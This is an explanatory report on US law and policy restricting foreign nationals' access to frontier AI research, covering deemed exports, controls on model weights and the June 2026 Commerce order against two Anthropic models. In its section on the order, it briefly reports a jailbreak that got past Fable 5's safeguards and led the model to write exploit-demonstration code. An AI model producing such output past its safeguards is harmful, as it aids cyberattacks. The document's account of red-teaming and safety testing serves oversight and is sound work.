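# Restricting foreign nationals' access to frontier AI research: law, security arguments and effects on safety work

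## Who counts as a foreign researcher, and what can be closed to them

Governments and companies can restrict foreign nationals' access to frontier AI research, which includes training the most capable AI models, managing their internal files, developing new methods and testing what the models can do. A government can refuse a foreign researcher entry to the country, require an employer to get a licence before sharing technical knowledge with her, or order a company to deny foreigners access to a model. Companies can also act on their own, by reserving a project for citizens or, where discrimination law allows it, by not hiring foreigners.

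Most of the law is American, as are the leading laboratories and the main disputes. Supporters of restriction worry about espionage, mainly by China, while critics reply that American AI depends on researchers from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how laboratories might screen their staff, cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes people who have since become citizens and, as worded, even Americans with a foreign degree, and most restrictions apply to neither group. The laboratories do not publish how many of their staff are legally foreigners, though Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta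 and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals.

### What a frontier laboratory holds

A frontier laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic builds general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Its staff collect and filter vast amounts of text and other data, then use thousands of specialised chips to train a model on this data. Further training shapes how the model behaves towards users. Before release, staff and outside testers check whether the model could help someone do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Customers usually send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model itself stays on computers the company controls.

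The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most compact thing to steal. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the weights of closed models as attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, but records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, since a careful thief or an embarrassed victim would have little reason to disclose a theft.

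Knowledge of training methods would help a rival build its next model, whereas weights give it one finished model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how insiders or outsiders might plant hidden loyalties in a model, calls such knowledge "algorithmic secrets" and judges its protection "significantly underdeveloped". One example is the chain of filters a laboratory applies to its training data. Few researchers know the whole chain, and the study recommends splitting the work between teams so that no single insider can describe all of it.

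Test results are also worth taking. A record of which attacks get past a model's safeguards is useful to someone who wants to misuse the public version, even without access to the weights. Researchers also carry useful knowledge in their heads, such as which experiments failed, which settings matter, and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. This kind of knowledge is part of the reason for the rules on sharing knowledge with foreigners set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports with both civilian and military uses. BIS says in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory.

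In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank what would most improve AI security. It ranked a national strategy for deterring states from theft or sabotage as most important. Some of its authors disclose a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the strategy is a job for governments and would bring those companies less business than several lower-ranked items.

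Safety research, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and preventing misuse, needs much of the same material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives testers the model's full internal workings and lets them retrain it, for instance to find out what it can do once it has been trained not to refuse requests. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Testers also do better work when they know about the training data and the company's own test results, and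 when they have enough time. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each of these also helps a spy. A tester who sees the word probabilities can work out parts of the model's design from them, and one who tests for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks, for example by letting testers analyze the model's internals through a controlled interface that never hands over the weights. Safety testers need much of what a spy wants, but they can often work without a copy of the weights and can mostly do without the tricks that make training cheaper. A rule that denies them access to the model itself, however, stops their work altogether.

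### Citizens, residents, visa holders and people abroad

American law distinguishes between researchers by citizenship and immigration status. Citizens, including naturalised ones, are exempt from almost every restriction aimed at foreigners. Permanent residents, or green card holders, may live and work in the country indefinitely but remain citizens of another. Visa holders have temporary permission to stay for a specific purpose, such as a degree or a particular job. Refugees and people granted asylum are a separate, protected group. Researchers abroad have no American status, although they may write papers with American colleagues or use American models remotely.

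Two terms, "foreign national" and "foreign person", apply across these groups. In ordinary usage, a foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen, including a green card holder. "Foreign person" is an export-law term that covers fewer individuals but also includes foreign companies and governments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose official text is govinfo's *Export Control Reform*, defines it to include any individual who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. Any individual who is a foreign person is therefore also a foreign national, but many foreign nationals, such as green card holders, are not foreign persons. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms.

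The difference between "foreign person" and "foreign national" can decide whether someone may do her job. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to two of its models, according to the letter as quoted by Bloomberg in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used the phrase "any foreign national" instead, and included the company's own employees. A green-card holder at Anthropic could have kept using the models under the letter's wording but not under the announcement's. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, then attributed the company's phrase to the directive itself. The difference had no practical effect only because Anthropic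 could not sort its users by nationality and switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department added to the confusion with a second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, which lifted the requirement for chosen organisations and their "foreign national" employees.

A criminal case from October 2026 illustrates the difference between a foreign national and a foreign person. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. He is therefore a foreign national but not a foreign person, so a licensing rule for foreign persons would not have restricted his access. The case is also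 weak evidence of foreign espionage. His lawyer points out that the government has charged him only under a law on secret recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

Other rules define these categories differently. Under a Justice Department regulation on sensitive data, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*, anyone physically in the United States is a "U.S. person", even a citizen of a country that the government regards as a threat. The Export Control Reform Act has a similar clause in its definition of a "United States person", so a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco is both a foreign person and a United States person under the same statute. Agencies also determine nationality differently. The Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State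 Department's rules for military technology count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held, and any country where she is now a permanent resident. An engineer who grew up as a Chinese citizen and later became Canadian is Canadian under the Commerce rules, but both Chinese and Canadian under the State rules.

### The kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who decides | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
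| Refusing or revoking a visa | Consular officers and the State Department, under laws from Congress and proclamations by the President; border officers can turn back a traveller who has a visa | Researchers abroad who want to study, work or attend a conference; visa holders already in the country; the universities and companies that invited them |
| Licensing the release of knowledge | BIS for civilian and dual-use technology; the State Department for military technology | Foreign persons, inside the United States or abroad, usually according to their country; employers, who must apply and wait |
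| Blocking use of a model | The company that runs the model; the Commerce Department, if it orders the company to act | Staff, outside testers and customers; sometimes citizens too, when a company cannot tell its users apart |
| Closing a workplace or project | The employer; the agency that owns or funds the site; Congress, by statute | Foreign staff, visitors and job applicants, often those from named countries |
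| Limiting publication or joint work | Companies and universities, through confidentiality terms; funding agencies, through grant conditions; governments, through licences and bans | Authors of every nationality, citizens included; co-authors and readers abroad |

These measures apply at different stages, so a researcher can satisfy one and still be stopped by another. A visa settles whether she may be in the country, but not what she may see there. BIS states that the licensing rules do not regulate hiring, so a company may lawfully employ a foreign engineer and still need a licence before showing her a particular design. Just Security points out that she has to stay away from that part of the work while the application is pending.

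Of the five restrictions, blocking the use of a model is the one governments adopted most recently. Laboratories have long chosen who gets early or less guarded versions of their models, each by its own criteria, and RUSI complains that even security researchers in these schemes often do not know what kind of access they have. The June order used export law to control who can use a model, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a novel step. The order also affected people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing, and an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada went to court over it.

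Workplaces can exclude people by nationality even without a licensing rule. In June 2026 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, urged the Energy Secretary to curb Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which are the government's own research sites. *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (IANS, 2026) reports that the senators relied on department data showing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, and that they have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit such access. The figure counts visits, so the number of visitors may be much smaller.

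Unlike the other restrictions, limits on publication also apply to citizens. They also affect licensing. Research that its authors intend to publish generally needs no export licence, but BIS does not extend this exclusion to work whose authors have accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons. A laboratory that keeps a method secret is therefore more likely to need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague.

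### Three researchers

Three invented people illustrate the differences. The Canadian tester is on a work visa and checks unreleased models for dangerous abilities at a laboratory in San Francisco. The Beijing applicant is a Chinese doctoral student with an offer from an American university, where he hopes to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The green-card holder was born in China, is still a Chinese citizen, and works on training methods at the same laboratory as the Canadian.

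The Beijing applicant first needs a consular officer to approve his visa. If he gets it, his university research will probably need no licence, because he and his supervisor intend to publish it. A summer job at a frontier laboratory could need one. Just Security notes that companies can release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence under existing exceptions, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For military technology, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

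The Canadian tester already has her visa, and her nationality makes most licensing questions easy. Her job makes some of them harder, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon may produce export-controlled information that she would read. Citizenship of a friendly country made no difference in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter covered foreign persons from every country.

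The green-card holder is not a foreign person, so her employer can show her controlled designs without a licence, including some that it might need a licence to show the Canadian. A ban on "Chinese nationals", like the one the two senators want for the national laboratories, would, on the ordinary meaning of the words, exclude her but not the Canadian. If she became a US citizen, the ban would no longer apply to her, though she would have the same relatives in China and the same knowledge of how to train models.

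## When sharing knowledge inside the United States counts as an export

American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa may therefore need a government licence, just as she would to email the design to China.

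The Commerce Department's power to require the licence comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress aimed to restrict exports of items that would add significantly to another country's military strength, while preserving American leadership in science and technology. These aims conflict when the people who maintain that lead are foreigners. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations, and *Part 734* of those regulations defines which items and acts they cover. Before sharing information with a foreign colleague, an employer has to establish whether it is on the government's control list and, if so, whether the listing requires a licence for the colleague's country.

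### Technology and its release

The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a guide for its researchers, lists blueprints, formulae and manuals as examples, along with skill training, consulting and working knowledge. Information that does not meet the definition, such as a laboratory's sales forecasts, is outside the regulations, however secret it is. Published information and research meant for publication are also exempt.

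The rule also covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but excludes object code, the form that a machine runs. An employer may therefore need a licence to show a foreign engineer a program's source code, even when it needs none to let her run the program. Model weights fit neither form neatly. In January 2025 BIS put some weights on its list as technology, but has since removed that entry.

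Speaking or writing to a foreign person can release technology, and so can letting them inspect equipment, if the inspection reveals how it works. Walking a visitor past closed server cabinets probably releases nothing. Giving someone a password requires the same permission as giving them the files, if the giver knows that the password will lead to an unauthorised release. A technician who can access files only in encrypted form has not received them, provided the encryption meets the regulations' standards. A laboratory can therefore employ foreigners to maintain its storage without getting a licence for everything on the disks.

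A foreign person's latest citizenship or permanent residence normally determines which country counts as the export's destination. According to *Deemed exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an employer should ask the bureau in doubtful cases, such as when there are signs that someone is involved in a missile or nuclear programme. BIS then looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties and decides which country the person has stronger ties to.

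### From control number to licence

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a number, such as 3A090, which covers certain advanced chips. The first digit stands for a field, such as electronics or computers, and the letter for a kind of item. An E in place of the A marks technology. An employer normally classifies its own technology but can ask BIS to do so if it is unsure. BIS can also give an item a temporary number while officials decide where it belongs. Any item that the regulations cover but the list does not specify is labelled EAR99. Most EAR99 items don't require a licence unless the recipient or her country is under special restrictions or the item is for a prohibited use.

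Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which determine the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. A company can therefore need a licence to show a document to an Iranian engineer but not to show it to a Canadian. Most of the entries that matter for AI concern chips. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that export controls applied to AI almost entirely through the chip rules until the Anthropic dispute of June 2026. A laboratory is therefore more likely to need a licence to show a Chinese engineer the design of a new AI chip than to show him its training methods, although a rival might value the methods more.

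The employer applies for the licence. According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the person will pass the technology on. BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as the safeguards in a technology control plan, which is the employer's written procedure for who may see what. The regulations give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but some kinds of delay don't count toward that limit. The employee has to stay off the part of the project that needs the licence during the wait.

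An employer may have to consider export licences before a foreign engineer arrives. For certain visa types, the employer must certify on Form I-129, the petition for a foreign worker, whether the job will require an export licence, according to *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the research organisation New Mexico Consortium.

Companies abroad have more freedom than American ones to share American technology with foreign employees. BIS lets a foreign company that lawfully holds such technology share it with its regular employees from third countries, including China, if it takes precautions. The company can meet this condition by screening these employees for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and having them sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the regulation, nationality does not by itself prohibit access. A British laboratory could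 show an American design to a screened Chinese employee in London without a further licence, while the American laboratory that made the design might need one to show it to a Chinese employee in California.

### Military technology and the case of John Roth

The State Department applies stricter rules to military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the items on the Munitions List. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, releasing "technical data" to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship. An employer may therefore be refused a licence for a researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago, because of the policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR, bars courts from reviewing what the government puts on the list. They can decide only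 whether a particular item fits the list's description.

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking these rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Roth* (2011), he was a consultant on an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. He proposed two graduate students for the work: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. Bonds was to handle the controlled data at the company that held the contract, while Dai worked at the university without that data. But Dai gained access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with a test device built for the project, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the device several times.

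The university's export control officer concluded that the data were controlled and warned Roth not to take anything from this phase of the project abroad. Roth then went on a lecture trip to China with a paper copy of one report, more reports on a flash drive and, on his laptop, a related proposal that contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

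A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, which covered both the trip and the students' access. He received four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. The Sixth Circuit replied that the controls apply at every stage of research meant to produce a military drone. Roth also argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List, but the court held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

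The decision does not criminalise mistakes, because the appeals court approved the trial judge's instruction that negligence, accident or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful would not be enough to convict. This did little to help Roth, who had been warned many times. An AI researcher whose model unexpectedly produced military data in front of a foreign colleague would have a much stronger defence, at least the first time. Wilful violations of the civilian rules are also crimes, punishable under the Export Control Reform Act by up to 20 years in prison.

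### Model weights on and off the control list

For a time, the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights, number 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do, and set the threshold there because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have a motive to steal them.

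Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, though an exception allowed many transfers to companies from 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. BIS intended to refuse licences for most other destinations. It argued that a single leak could be irreversible, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere.

The rule was much more lenient towards foreign staff. Its licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or in one of the 18 partners. A Chinese engineer at OpenAI could have worked on the weights of the company's largest model without a licence, but OpenAI would have needed one to send the same weights to an Indian company in Delhi. The exemption would also have covered a tester of any nationality working in the United States for a British organisation. The rule was BIS's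 only general control on weights, so laboratories were left to manage the risk from insiders themselves. The rule also added no restriction on using a model over the internet.

BIS suspended enforcement of the rule, without repealing it, almost four months after President Trump retook office in January 2025 and two days before companies had to comply. Some commentary gets this wrong. Rozenshtein, for example, writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

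| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect and creates 4E091 |
| 15 January 2025 | The Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes the rule |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and tells its officials not to enforce it |
| 15 May 2025 | Companies would have had to start complying |
| 17 August 2026 | The regulations in force still refer to 4E091 |
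| 19 November 2026 | The Federal Register publishes a new rule, in force the same day, that removes 4E091 |

In its May 2025 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) correctly describes a plan to rescind the rule, despite its misleading title. The notice came 18 months later, as part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that BIS had never enforced the earlier rule. In the meantime, a company that sent covered weights abroad without a licence was relying on BIS's promise, contrary to the text of the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule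 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in this period about which parts of the rule were still valid.

The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign persons' access to two Anthropic models. The entry could not have justified denying Anthropic's own foreign employees access, because the exemption for staff of American companies covered them.

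The November 2026 rule mainly concerns Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China, and does not replace the old control on weights with a new one. Chip suppliers and data centre operators now need a licence if a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply when a customer from elsewhere uses the data centre to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide one to it. Because the rule depends on where a company is headquartered, it does not stop a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory from using the same chips.

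BIS may lack the authority to do all of this. It used to advise that providing computing power was a service, not an export. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is therefore unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act supports every part of the new rule.

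### When a model's answer is controlled technology

A model that is not on any control list can still produce controlled technology. The definition depends on what the information is used for, whether a person or a machine wrote it. For example, a foreign tester might ask a model how to fix a fault in a machine for making advanced chips. If the model gives a correct, unpublished answer that a human specialist would need a licence to share with her, the laboratory may have made a deemed export. Just Security argues that laboratories have to judge this case by case, and expects that most employees will never need to see or generate anything controlled.

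Safety testers are more likely than most staff to receive controlled information, because they work with unreleased models, which often have weaker safeguards than the public versions, and some of them deliberately try to get information about weapons. A laboratory cannot always tell beforehand whether an answer will contain civilian technology or military technical data, and it cannot get a licence to share military data with Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that laboratories may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, though not from the models in general. It also recommends keeping a log of what staff ask and what the model replies. The file-access records used in other industries would miss controlled information that a model generates for the first time.

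This argument has limits. Much of the information about weapons that a model can produce is already published, and so exempt. A wrong answer is also hard to describe as information necessary for making anything, and a tester may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Rozenshtein says only that the definition arguably includes a model's output.

Using a model over the internet does not necessarily count as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, summarises a series of BIS opinions on software that foreigners use on an American server. BIS saw no export as long as the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On this view, a customer in Paris receives an export if the model provides a controlled design, but not if it writes a poem. Rozenshtein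 therefore doubts that remote use is an export in itself. He argues that to ban all foreign use of a model, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards cannot be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

### Licence requirements by letter

BIS can require a licence for particular exports without changing the control list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately and only to the recipient, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 it used one against Anthropic. The item doesn't need its own entry on the list, so BIS can use a letter to control a technology for which it has written no rule.

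The November 2026 rule gives BIS a similar power over chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can inform a company that certain items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in one of the restricted data centres.

The main argument for these letters is that BIS can issue them quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare, which would be far too long if a dangerous ability had just been discovered in a model already on sale. But letters are much harder for employers to plan for than a list. A laboratory can look up a control number before hiring someone to see whether that person will need a licence, but it can't check the requirements of a letter BIS hasn't sent yet. Just Security calls for the government to publish a general framework so that laboratories don't have to infer the rules from orders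 to single companies.

### The Canadian tester and the green-card holder

The Canadian tester is on a work visa, so she is a foreign person. Suppose her manager wants to show her the source code for an unpublished training method. The code is subject to the regulations but probably has no entry on the control list. That would make it EAR99, and the company could show it to her without a licence. If he wanted to show her the design of an advanced chip, he would have to check what its entry requires for Canada, which is usually much less than for China. The weights of the company's models have had no entry since 19 November 2026. Even while entry 4E091 was in the regulations, she would have been exempt as an employee of an American company.

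Her own tests could cause more trouble, because the company might need the State Department's permission for her to read an answer containing military technical data. The company's simplest solution is to give the weapons questions to someone who is not a foreign person.

That could be the green-card holder, who can read the answers without a licence although she is a Chinese citizen. But if she reads a controlled answer from her test results aloud to the Canadian, she has released it to a foreign person, which is a deemed export. The ordinary export rules also apply when she travels. If she visits her parents in Beijing with controlled files on her laptop, she has exported the files to China, even if she never opens them. Encrypting them might not help, because the exemption for encrypted data excludes data intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo.

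## The June 2026 order cutting foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to its two newest models without a licence. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on an AI model. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

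### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

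Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that a licence was now required to send the models out of the United States, move them between or within other countries, or release them to a foreign person on American soil. The last requirement covered Anthropic's own employees on work visas. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but, as News Times reports, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

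Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The company's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and negotiations lasted two weeks.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. The department was apparently less worried about these employees than about the general public.

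The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was at first available only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for other partners, including some abroad.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick linked the decision to promises from Anthropic, such as to detect and address security risks proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

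- to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious misuse and ways around the safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work with other companies on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded. None of the four commitments restricts foreign employees or requires the company to check its users' nationality.

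### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

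Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

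Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had also got the model to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had not mentioned this code on 12 June. But it then gave the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones and one from a Chinese company, and all of them could produce the demonstration.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, and the administration was fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. Still, Anthropic's account is easier to check, because the company named the models that could do the same thing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security.

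The government has disclosed much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have had a different view on 12 June, but nobody has published one.

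The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed official gave Axios another reason. The official said the restrictions would last until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. That would have been a reason to delay the model even if nobody had found a jailbreak.

None of these explanations shows why nationality should matter, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one. But export law gives the department power over foreign persons and not over Americans at home. Lutnick may have restricted all foreigners because that was the quickest legal way to limit a model he considered dangerous.

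Anthropic ended the dispute over the jailbreak by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

### What the order could lawfully control

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when an item might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that he used this rule against people from every country without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

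Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned both choices in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence use, and whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the Act requires. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and argued that an "is informed" letter did not require their review.

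Even if Lutnick chose the right provisions, they apply only to exports and similar transfers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control.

| What the department controls | Who loses access | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who would otherwise receive a copy | Strong |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive controlled technology in an answer | Arguable for particular answers, weak for a ban on the whole model |
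| Any use of the running model | All foreign users, including staff who only type in questions | Weak under current law |

Rozenshtein considers the **weights** the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, too, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so this legal ground applies mainly to foreign employees, and perhaps only to those who work with the weights directly. It might exclude an engineer who retrains the model, but not a colleague who only asks it questions. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

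A model's answer can arguably be controlled technology, for example if it explains how to build certain tools for cyberattacks. A control on such answers would affect only the foreign users who received them. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers might help someone make. Until a model writes such an answer, a user has at most potential access to the technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release.

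A total ban on this ground would require proof that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers. The public evidence makes this hard to prove, because the reported jailbreak produced only output that weaker models could also produce.

**Any use of the running model.** This is the weakest ground, and the department needed it to cut off ordinary foreign users. BIS's past opinions on cloud software count against it, because users of Fable 5 never see the model's weights or source code.

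The department's best reply is that use can lead to copying. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, although a customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 doesn't receive object code either.

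The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might be exempt as software that Anthropic had already distributed widely. This is less convincing, because the essay's main argument assumes that users never receive the model. If they don't, Anthropic has hardly distributed it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of an American item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

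The vote suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. The bill's sponsor, Republican Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Rozenshtein also takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use.

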